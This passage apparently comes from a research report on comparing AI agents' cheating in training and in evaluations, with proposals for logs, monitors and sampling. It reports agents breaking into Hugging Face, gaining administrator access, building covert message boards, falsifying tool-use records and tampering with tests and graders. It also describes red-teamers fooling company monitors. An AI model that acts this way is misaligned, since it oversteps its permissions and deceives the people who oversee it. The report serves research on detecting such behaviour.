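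OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. METR hadn't seen it beforehand and had no mandate to check its claims. The lengths in the table come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 91 pages | 37 pages |
| Period | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July | April to July, and OpenAI's response |
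| Scale | About 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack; over 70,000 messages and files | Code run on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers; four private code repositories downloaded |
| Main motive | Learning how the scorer worked | Finding solutions to the tasks |
| Earlier training | Outside the agreed scope | OpenAI's own review |

The figures for scale don't conflict, because METR counted agents and messages while OpenAI described the damage, but the accounts of motive differ. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR had Sol examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol labeled 97 as showing an interest in the scorer and 89 as showing an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

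METR's explanation fits better because the agents could already generate correct flags. They had little use for a stolen answer, but they needed to know whether the scorer would accept their flag. Still, the two motives were often hard to separate, and the investigators didn't have time to check Sol's classifications in detail.

In CAISI's scheme, stealing solutions is solution contamination, while studying the scorer to fool it is closer to grader gaming. Two analysts who read different official accounts of the same attack could therefore record different exploit types.

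The reports also seem to disagree about the falsified records. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR, however, found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log, but neither report establishes whether they did. Anyone comparing training logs with evaluation transcripts would need to know which log the agents could alter.

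### What had already happened in training

The public knows about the earlier behaviour in training mainly from OpenAI's report and a talk the company gave on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. The main events were:

- **8 May:** During a training run, an agent needed files from Google Drive but had no internet access. It tried to get out through the package service and failed, but left a file there.
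- **12 May:** An agent in another training run was missing a file and left a note asking other agents for it. Agents that found such notes began leaving their own.
- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through the service. At around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI didn't allow.
- **11 June:** OpenAI started training a new "highly persistent" model, according to a timeline of the Black Hat talk by the software developer Simon Willison.
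- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the board. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- **4 to 7 July:** The agents' activity made the service crash. OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt the service, which erased the old messages, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training of the internal research model that had led the attack.

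Training of the model responsible did not end until about two months after OpenAI's internal team noticed the behaviour. OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents weren't aware of the message board or its significance. It concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals. The commentary *What happened OpenAI and HuggingFace* calls it an "utterly insane move" to let training continue after the service had crashed.

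Before the incident, OpenAI monitored chains of thought mostly when its staff used models for coding, rather than in research runs. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The early training transcripts could therefore have been useful well before July if the company had been searching them this way.

After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of attempts from past training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In the vast majority of cases, the model had found answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

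Some training cases were test tampering. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It found a flaw that gave it access to the library's code, which it copied into its submission. The copy earned a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. In another task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no button to do it. It gave itself administrator access to the machine and changed the time that way, which also earned a reward.

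The rate of this kind of unauthorised probing rose over the part of one training run that OpenAI plotted. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same during one run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit began as a side effect of training agents to collaborate through an official tool, and that training then reinforced it.

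These records make it plausible that training led agents to build the boards. OpenAI trained the internal model while the earlier board and the route to the internet were available, and agents built a new board soon after the company wiped the old one. But agents may also have easily come up with the idea on their own. METR found that the agent that started the main July board didn't know other agents had set up a different one about five hours earlier. To separate these explanations, someone could give the same tasks to a checkpoint from before May and see whether its agents also built a board.

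OpenAI's follow-up tests also suggest that someone studying only the released product could have missed the behaviour. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and agent software from its public products reduced the model's tendency to break into infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Some agents in the July evaluation had much larger reasoning budgets than customers can use, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board.

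### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has taken a different approach, letting METR examine the evidence behind Anthropic's written assessments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) addresses whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions on their own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This question is much broader than whether the models tampered with tests.

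METR received an unredacted draft, an internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and unredacted sample data from earlier alignment assessments. It also interviewed key employees. Some of its questions were about a "deceptive AI persona" that Anthropic had seen in early snapshots of the model, how Anthropic had dealt with it, and whether training pressure could have made the chain of thought less useful for monitoring.

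METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. The public can read the questions but not Anthropic's answers. Checklist answers give an evaluator more limited access than logs do.

METR judged Anthropic's redactions reasonable. They covered details of how the company filters data, trains models and changes them between generations, and the public version marked each one. The only redacted information METR considered material to its assessment was about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of this information to the public version.

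METR's review seems to have changed Anthropic's report. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluations would reveal bad intentions. Opus 4 might, in theory, act on a bad goal by something like instinct, without stating the goal in its reasoning.

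For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, METR again received an unredacted version of the report. It found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in some places.

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the section on "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, that section sets out a formal model of how misalignment could lead to catastrophe. It is one of three threat models in the 186-page report. Such a review can test whether the company's argument is coherent, but it serves a different purpose from counting the exploits found in training.

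METR also received transcripts from Anthropic about the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models reached the open internet. Its list of publications up to 5 November includes no report on those incidents. So far, Anthropic's own assessment is the main public account of whether training contributed to them.

### Testing the companies' monitors

METR has also examined the systems that companies use to find misbehaviour in their own agents. These tests bear on the disclosure rate.

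In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat some of its monitoring and security systems. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors couldn't see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat, presumably because the models do much of their planning in text that a monitor can read.

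In October, METR published a similar test of OpenAI's internal monitoring system. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on the test and found several new vulnerabilities.

Neither result shows how often a monitor catches ordinary cheating. A skilled person trying to defeat a monitor finds its worst weaknesses, but a model that edits a test to finish a coding task may not try to hide the change.

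### Embedded evaluators and their independence

The arrangements announced in autumn 2026 could give outsiders longer and more regular access. A METR team works inside Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions to what the team writes but can't veto it. OpenAI's four assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish their own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

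In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited the public report to 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, while the investigators' private version contained over 100. The investigators paraphrased other excerpts and agreed with OpenAI on wording to mark redactions. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

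The investigation's scope probably limited the findings more than the redactions did. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators had seven questions to answer, one of which OpenAI had added. They weren't asked whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour had developed in training. They also didn't cover an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, the public still knows very little about that attack, which involved a different internal model.

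Some critics objected to calling such an investigation independent. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the data and the AI model that analysed it, and could remove passages from the report. It could also decline to invite the investigators next time. One critic wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when investigating plane crashes. Others were glad to have an outside account at all, and pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back to see more data.

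METR had already answered part of this criticism in a footnote to its report. It said that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns had affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions. METR still stood by its substantive claims and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming.

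This answer is candid, but it concedes much of the critics' point. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, so money isn't the main concern. An evaluator that needs permission to return has a reason to be gentle, even if everything it publishes is true. The Anthropic terms rule out a veto, but the company can still end the arrangement, and that puts pressure on the evaluator.

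### Whether anyone compared training with evaluation

None of these cases has produced a systematic comparison of the exploit types in a model's training with those in its evaluations. The table shows how close each came.

| Case | Training records outsiders could use | Evaluation records | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 classifier pilot, 2025 | None | 25 of METR's own queries, with reasoning | OpenAI ran the classifier and supplied the cases |
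| Review of Anthropic's 2025 risk report | Answers to some questions about training and early snapshots | Sample data from alignment assessments | Checklist answers not published |
| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | Outside the scope | About 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Part of the planned access | Part of the planned access | No veto; narrow redactions |
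| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Checkpoints, training attempts or data, depending on the assessor | Depends on the agreed scope | Redactions and possible delay |

The closest thing to a comparison is OpenAI's own search of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI found agents looking up answers, probing infrastructure and communicating without permission in both. For the incident's main model, this is better evidence of overlap than a match between two companies' published lists, because OpenAI could search the training runs that contributed to that model.

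OpenAI started from an attack and looked for similar behaviour in the past. Suppose an evaluation reveals three kinds of cheating, and a developer searches its training logs for those three and finds them all. The matched share is 100%, but the search would miss other cheats that appeared only in training, as well as cheats in the evaluation that nobody had noticed. To measure the overlap, OpenAI would have had to search both sets of records for the same full list of exploit types, including those that played no part in the attack.

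## What logs and access a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would search a model's training transcripts and its evaluation transcripts for the same list of exploit types, using the same methods. Apollo Research and METR have both published proposals that would give outsiders much of the access this requires. Neither proposal is mainly about test tampering, so the log record and protocol described after them combine these proposals with published tools for recording and detecting cheating.

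### Training-run assessments

Apollo Research wants outsiders to do training-run assessments, which examine how a model developed during training as well as how it turned out. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't want. A model might scheme visibly for part of its training and then learn to conceal it, so tests of the final checkpoint could miss it. They would also miss a cheat that the developer had already trained away.

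In a checkpoint test, the evaluator works with saved versions of the model and sees no training data. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the transcripts, or give direct access to the evaluator, who can then adjust the tests as they learn more. Such tests could show that a model began replacing scoring functions halfway through RL and stopped before release, but not whether it did so in its training tasks or whether a grader rewarded the tampering.

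A data inspection covers what went into training: the examples the model learned to imitate, the RL environments and graders, and the training attempts with their scores. It could show that one broken grader rewarded a cheat thousands of times, or that hundreds of graders each rewarded it a little. Apollo expects a single faulty dataset to be much easier to fix than a weak pressure across many environments. Inspectors would also need some details of the training method. For example, if the developer discards bad attempts instead of giving them low scores, a cheat in the log may never have affected the model.

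In a process review, the developer shares a record of what it noticed and whether it responded by going back to an earlier checkpoint, repairing an environment or adding training data. This would reveal episodes such as the three days of training that Anthropic discarded. Apollo also wants reviewers to consider the decisions together. If a developer repeatedly sees alarming reasoning and responds with examples of nicer-looking reasoning, it may teach the model to conceal its reasoning, even if each response was sensible on its own.

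Apollo acknowledges that developers are already good at finding reward hacking that interferes with training and have a commercial reason to look for it. Outsiders would probably add little to that debugging, but a comparison with evaluations still needs them to check the developer's count of cheats in training.

### Protecting trade secrets

Some training information is valuable only in bulk, such as millions of transcripts. Apollo suggests that evaluators analyse this on the developer's computers, with limits on how much data can leave. Other secrets, such as the details of an algorithm, fit in a sentence or two. No technical control can make an evaluator forget these, so developers have to rely on nondisclosure agreements.

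Apollo describes three ways to reduce the exposure further:

- **Narrow slices:** The developer and evaluator choose two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, and the evaluator sees only the training data from between them. This is an efficient way to look for the cause of a sudden rise in tampering. It can't give a rate for the whole run, because they chose the slice for being unusual.
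- **Outdated runs:** The evaluator studies an older training run, whose secrets are worth less. This is a good way to develop a method, but the results may not apply to current models.
- **Grading prompts run by the developer:** The evaluator writes instructions for a model that looks for a certain behaviour in transcripts. The developer runs it on the training data and returns the scores, perhaps with a few transcripts so that the evaluator can improve the prompt.

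Apollo suggests returning the transcripts with the highest scores, or those that several grading models disagree on. For a comparison of rates, the developer would also need to return a large random sample, since the high-scoring transcripts leave out any cases the prompt missed.

Keeping the data on the developer's computers also protects it if someone attacks the evaluator. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

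### METR's proposals

METR's July 2026 proposal describes how outsiders could investigate serious incidents involving AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the environments, to reconstruct what happened
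- interview staff
- run classifiers over the training data, for instance to find out how often similar incidents occurred in training
- ideally, see how the behaviour changes after retraining without particular parts of the data (an ablation test)

The classifiers would help measure overlap, and the ablation tests would help establish its cause. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

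An investigation of this kind starts from a known incident, so a comparison also needs transcripts from ordinary training, in which nobody has noticed anything wrong.

METR has since published a broader proposal for informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. It describes how developers could work with METR to produce and share evidence. One part covers a developer's internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. The question about training also arises whenever visible cheating falls from one model to the next.

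Public evidence is especially important while the methods are new. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could check. There are also no settled methods for measuring the risk. If an evaluator certified that a model cheats equally often in training and in tests but didn't publish its definitions and counts, nobody else could judge the claim.

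Investigators also depend on records the developer kept before anyone knew they would be needed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators on request. The information about tools should cover the software that passes data between the model and its tools. If that software hides some error messages, for example, an agent may fail to fix a bug because it never saw the error.

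### Records that show what an agent changed

A transcript lists an agent's commands but may not show all of the commands' effects. Several research teams have built tools that also record files, scoring code and rewards.

Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, describes training tasks with a record that the agent can't alter. The agent can act only through software that logs each command, and a program outside its reach adds a cryptographic signature before the command takes effect. Editing the record later breaks the signature. The log contains each command, its result, the output the agent saw and a fingerprint of every file in the workspace. A separate program calculates the reward from this record and the final state of the task's services, without using the agent's account of what it did. Anyone with the record can recalculate the reward.

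Ghosh tested three Claude models on replacing a leaked security key without opening other services' secrets. In 11 of 24 attempts, the agent opened a forbidden file by searching the whole repository for the leaked key. The log recorded the search, but a grader that checked only the final state would have missed the violation. When Ghosh restated the rule at the search step and explained that filtering the results didn't make the search acceptable, no agent opened the file in 24 attempts. Many of the agents had probably misunderstood the rule rather than decided to break it.

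Ghosh also requires every grader to give full marks to honest solutions and zero to scripted cheats before it is released. The three published tasks come with 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats, including faked test runs. Ghosh's company, Cygnux Labs, offers further tasks under a commercial licence, so it has an interest in the method's success.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) uses a simpler method for machine-learning tasks. It logs file access and every change the agent makes to the code, then compares the score reported in the agent's workspace with one from a protected copy of the scoring code. When the agent could edit the code used to score it, scripted attacks succeeded every time. Scoring with the protected copy stopped these attacks, and blocking access to test data stopped attacks that read it during training. Neither protection stopped the other kind of attack, so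 both were needed.

Unscripted agents tried to change the scoring code in about half of the episodes. This rate may reflect the agents' design more than the models. Both models had a rate of 0.5, and each ran equally often in two agent designs, so agents with one design may have tried every time and agents with the other never. The detectors raised no false alarms in the control runs, but the control agent made no changes. An honest agent that edits many files would be a harder test.

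*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the loopholes in a task from those an agent uses. In one task, agents had to work out which telecom records belonged together. Some wrote a program to do it, while others downloaded the hidden answers, and both groups received the same reward. BenchShield checks the task for loopholes beforehand, then uses records from the evaluation software to tell whether the agent used one.

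Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield on 456 transcripts that people had labelled, drawn from over 31,000 public agent runs. It was 96% accurate at telling an open loophole from one that the agent had used, compared with 36% for a detector that was given only the transcript. Before any agent ran, BenchShield found between 77% and 100% of the known exploit routes, depending on the benchmark. About 69% of the labelled transcripts contained reward hacking, but researchers deliberately provoked some of it, so this isn't an estimate of how often agents normally cheat.

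### A shared log record

Developers and evaluators could compare cheating much more easily if they recorded it in the same format. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) showed in *RH-Detect* that this is feasible for public data by converting 92,761 rows from eleven datasets into one format with six categories of behaviour. Each row also records how its label was verified and whether the model was using tools over several turns.

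Training logs need additional fields. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training small models, has chapters on auditing rewards, keeping a manifest for each run and pinning software versions. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so a log of rewards alone would have looked like progress.

The table combines these ideas into one record per attempt. The last column names a published source for each field or for a similar one, but the combination is new.

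| Field | What to record | Related published work |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and grader | Version of the task, tools, agent software and grader | Ghosh; Verma |
| Checkpoint | Saved version of the model and stage of training | Apollo Research |
| Actions | Every command or tool call, with its result | Ghosh; Ezell and colleagues |
| File access | Files opened or changed, including tests and scoring code | Atinafu and Cohen |
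| Reasoning | Raw chain of thought, or a note that it is missing or summarised | Ezell and colleagues |
| Score | Reward, its components and whether the attempt affected training | Verma, in part |
| Independent outcome check | Result from a second grader that the agent couldn't reach | Atinafu and Cohen |
| Monitor score | Score, with the monitor's version and instructions | Quan and colleagues |
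| Human label | Exploit type, whether it worked and how sure the reviewer was | Zheng and colleagues, in part |
| Developer's response | What the developer did next and when, or that it did nothing | Apollo Research |

When o3 replaced the equality operator, this record would have shown a passing score. The file-access field would have shown nothing unusual, because o3 didn't edit the scoring file. A second grader that converted the output to ordinary numbers before comparing it should reject the answer. The disagreement between the two graders would lead a reviewer to the code, even if the monitor had missed the replacement.

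A disagreement between the two scores doesn't always mean the agent cheated. In Atinafu and Cohen's control runs, the scores differed in 7 of 120 episodes for one model and 4 of 120 for the other, although the agent had changed nothing. They labelled these cases inconclusive, and a shared record should allow that label too.

Agents may also falsify the record, as some did in the Hugging Face incident. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical. Signed logs would help because an agent can't edit them without leaving evidence, but they wouldn't stop a developer from leaving out whole transcripts. That would be harder if the developer numbered every attempt and sent the evaluator a fingerprint of each day's log as soon as it was complete. The evaluator could later choose which numbers to inspect. A missing transcript would leave a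 gap in the numbering, and if one had been altered, that day's log would no longer match its fingerprint.

User sessions need stricter limits because they can contain private code and conversations. The developer could run the monitor on them internally and share only counts, or leave them out and say so. Ghosh's logs replace passwords and keys with names or fingerprints. Doing the same for user sessions would remove some of the risk but would leave personal information in ordinary text.

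Evaluators can also use sessions that people have already made available, as Transluce did with the SWE-chat collection. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case from that study in which an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. If a training log had the same fields, that case would be easy to match with the deletion of failing tests that Anthropic reported.

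### Defining the exploits first

In the protocol, the developer and evaluator agree on a list of exploit types, with examples and rules for borderline cases, before anyone reads the transcripts. They deposit a dated copy with a third party so that neither can adjust the categories to fit the results.

The list should use narrow types that analysts can later combine into broader ones. *RH-Detect*, for example, splits test tampering across three broad categories. It counts modifying a test as evaluation gaming, patching the program that runs the tests as environment exploitation, and overwriting the grading function as reward tampering. If a developer stored only these categories, nobody could later separate a changed test from a stolen answer key, because both would be recorded as evaluation gaming.

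The rules should also state whether failed attempts count and whether looking at a project's history is cheating if the agent finds nothing useful. Each label should describe what the agent did, and a separate field should describe what it seems to have intended. Reviewers will need an "other" category for new exploits. They can add these exploits to the list during the study, but must then search both sets of records again for them.

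### Running the same monitor on both records

Next, the developer and evaluator run the same monitor, with the same instructions, on the training and evaluation transcripts. The monitor should see the same kinds of information in both. If the evaluator has only summaries of the model's reasoning, the developer should also run the monitor on training transcripts with the reasoning replaced by summaries.

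Removing a model's reasoning from transcripts can help one monitor and hurt another. Quan and colleagues measured how often a monitor gave a cheating transcript a higher score than an honest one. Without the reasoning, this figure rose from 0.779 to 0.849 for a small Qwen monitor but fell from 0.977 to 0.950 for Qwen Flash. A developer and an evaluator could therefore report different cheating rates for the same behaviour if only one of them gave its monitor the reasoning.

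The same monitor can be better at finding cheats in one record than in the other. On two datasets in which agents used tools over several turns, the four strongest monitors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and the share of cheats they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. These datasets differ in other ways too, so the longer format may not be the only reason. But if training transcripts were long and evaluation transcripts short, the evaluation could appear to contain more cheating even when the true rates were equal.

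To measure this problem, the evaluator could add known cheats, such as scripted ones like Ghosh's, to both sets of transcripts and see how many the monitor finds. If it found 80% of them in evaluation transcripts but only 50% in training transcripts, the raw counts would not be comparable. Scripted cheats may be more obvious than real ones, so these figures would probably overstate the share of real cheats the monitor finds.

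Developers could also train against the shared monitor, which might teach the model to evade it. They may still have good reason to penalise detected cheating, as Qwen did, so banning such training would have a downside.

It would be better for the evaluator to keep a second monitor that the developer's training staff never see. The developer would also record whether any monitor's score affected the reward or the choice of training data. If the shared monitor showed a sharp fall in cheating but the private one did not, the model would probably have learned to evade the shared monitor. If both showed a fall, people could read a random sample to help confirm it.

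At least one company already has a system it could adapt. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists monitoring during training among the company's main methods.

### Taking random as well as flagged transcripts

Reviewers should read a sample of flagged transcripts, which provides many examples of cheating, and a random sample of unflagged ones, which shows what the monitor missed. They can then use both samples to estimate the total amount of cheating.

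Suppose a monitor flags 26,000 of a million training transcripts. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged transcripts and confirm cheating in 150, or 15%, which implies about 3,900 cases among all 26,000. They also read 3,000 of the 974,000 unflagged transcripts and find cheating in three, which implies about 974 more cases. The estimated total is 4,874 cases, or about 0.5% of all transcripts, and the monitor flagged about 80% of these cases.

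That 80% is uncertain because it depends on only three missed cases. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 95%. Most of the flags in this example are also wrong because cheating is rare, even though the monitor wrongly flags only 2.2% of honest transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the same false-alarm rate in Quan and colleagues' test, the lowest of the six monitors.

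If reviewers find no cases at all, they can still calculate an upper limit. For a cheat that occurs in a fraction *p* of transcripts, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 random transcripts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If an evaluator finds no tampering in about 3,000 transcripts, the rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of transcripts, so a limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000. In 127 attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 on eight tasks, Ghosh saw no agent take a shortcut that a grader would reward, but the 95% limit on the rate is still about 2.3%.

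The limit of 0.1% depends on several conditions:

- **Reviewers recognise every cheat.** If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 0.2%.
- **The transcripts are independent.** RL often uses several attempts at the same task. If the sample consisted of 375 groups of eight attempts, and all eight always behaved alike, it would be worth only 375 transcripts, and the limit would be about 0.8%. Taking one attempt from each group avoids this.
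- **The question is about the whole run.** If a loophole exists in only 1% of training attempts, a sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of them. Finding no cheats in those 30 would be compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 10% where the loophole exists.

The evaluator should therefore also take separate samples from environments where a particular exploit is possible. A tool like BenchShield could identify these environments in advance. Reviewers would need about 2,300 transcripts from each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between cheating rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

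### Swapping the tasks

Training and evaluation normally differ in tasks, agent software, instructions, effort settings and model version, so comparing existing transcripts can't separate the effects of these differences. The evaluator should therefore run its own tasks on checkpoints from training, and run some of the developer's training tasks in its own setup.

Suppose the final model replaces the scoring function in 6% of evaluation attempts but only 0.1% of training attempts. The evaluator could then run the training tasks in its own setup. If the model replaces the scoring function in 5% of those attempts, the setup probably causes most of the difference. If the rate stays near 0.1%, the tasks probably matter more.

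Running the evaluation tasks on earlier checkpoints would show when the tampering began. If a checkpoint from before RL already replaced the scoring function in 6% of attempts, RL would be an unlikely source. If the rate rose from zero to 6% during RL, RL would be a more plausible source, and the developer could narrow its inspection to the training data from the steepest part of the rise. The developer could then retrain from an earlier checkpoint with the suspect environments repaired, which would be the most direct test of the cause and probably the most expensive.

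The developer would need to hold some training tasks back from training, because the model may remember the answers to tasks it has already practised. The evaluator's own tasks could also end up in the developer's training data. The evaluator can put a unique string of characters in every copy, as Ghosh does, so that the developer can search for the tasks and remove them.

### Labelling without knowing the source

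Reviewers should label the selected transcripts without knowing which came from training, which model produced them or what score the monitor gave. Someone else should first put the transcripts in the same layout and shuffle them. Two reviewers should label each transcript separately, and a third should resolve disagreements. Reviewers may still recognise a training task from its style, so they should also guess each transcript's source, and the labelling shouldn't be treated as blind if they usually guess correctly.

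Labellers can probably judge what an agent did more reliably than why it did it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action isn't enough to establish misalignment, because investigations of alarming behaviour have often found a harmless explanation. For example, Ghosh's agents stopped opening the forbidden file once the rule was clearer. Labellers should record opening the file as a rule violation and leave the motive open unless they have further evidence.

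Reading the transcripts is the most labour-intensive step. If the study uses 3,000 unflagged and 1,000 flagged transcripts from each setting, two people each have to read 8,000 transcripts. At 15 minutes per transcript, that takes 4,000 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Transcripts that run to millions of tokens would take much longer, and reviewers would need a model to find the relevant parts.

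Automated searches take much less work per transcript. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) that the scan flagged. A scan for changed test files could work similarly, but it would miss tricks that leave those files unchanged, such as o3's equality operator.

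Collecting better records also takes time. When agents worked without a script, Atinafu and Cohen's protected scoring increased the median running time by about 25% to 31%. A developer might accept this for a sample of training attempts but not for an entire run. Apollo points out that evaluators can work while training continues, so the assessment itself needn't delay a release.

### Publishing counts, denominators and zeros

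The final report should give the number of cheats of each type, the number of transcripts in which that type was possible and the number that reviewers read. It should include the types that they looked for and didn't find. The figures in this table are invented to show the format:

| Exploit type | Training sample | Evaluation sample |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the scoring function | 0 of 3,000 | 24 of 3,000 |
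| Editing test files | 45 of 3,000 | 30 of 3,000 |
| Reading a later fix in the project's history | 6 of 3,000 | Not possible |

The zero in the top row puts the training rate below about 0.1%, compared with 0.8% in evaluation, so the two rates almost certainly differ if reviewers were equally good at spotting the exploit in both. The difference in the middle row, 1.5% against 1%, could be due to chance. In the bottom row, "not possible" means the evaluator had removed the project's later history, so we can't tell from this result whether the model would have used it.

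Publishing sample counts also avoids one objection about secrecy, because a count of 45 in a random sample of 3,000 doesn't reveal how many episodes the training run contained. If naming an exploit type would disclose a secret, the evaluator could publish a broader category and state that it had done so.

Readers also need to know the terms on which the evaluator worked. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state that they based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report and didn't have the wider access announced in October. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR's changes in response to its feedback didn't alter the conclusions. A comparison of training and evaluation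 should disclose similar terms, who chose the transcripts, and whether the developer could see the private monitor.

### A cheaper version

A developer and evaluator could start with one finished training run and ten exploit types that the evaluator has already seen in its own tests. The developer would run the evaluator's grading prompt on 3,000 random training transcripts. People would then check every flagged transcript and 300 of the others. If they found no cheating in those 300, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contained cheating.

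This would show whether any of the ten exploits was common in training. A single confirmed case would prove that the exploit occurred in training, and its score would show whether the grader rewarded it. The study couldn't rule out rare exploits or find the cause of a match. It would also miss many cheats that occurred only in training, because the evaluator would supply the list of exploits.

An even simpler study would need no training data. The developer could choose one task on which the final model often cheats, run each of five checkpoints on it 200 times, and return the transcripts. A checkpoint that never cheated in 200 attempts would have a cheating rate below about 1.5% on that task. The results would show roughly when the model began cheating this way, but not whether it ever did so during actual training.

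Outsiders wouldn't need a company's permission to study open models whose training environments and checkpoints are published. They could rerun the training tasks, apply the same monitor to their own evaluations and publish every transcript. But unless the developer had also published its original training transcripts, outsiders could only measure how those checkpoints behave now. They couldn't count the cheats that were rewarded during training.
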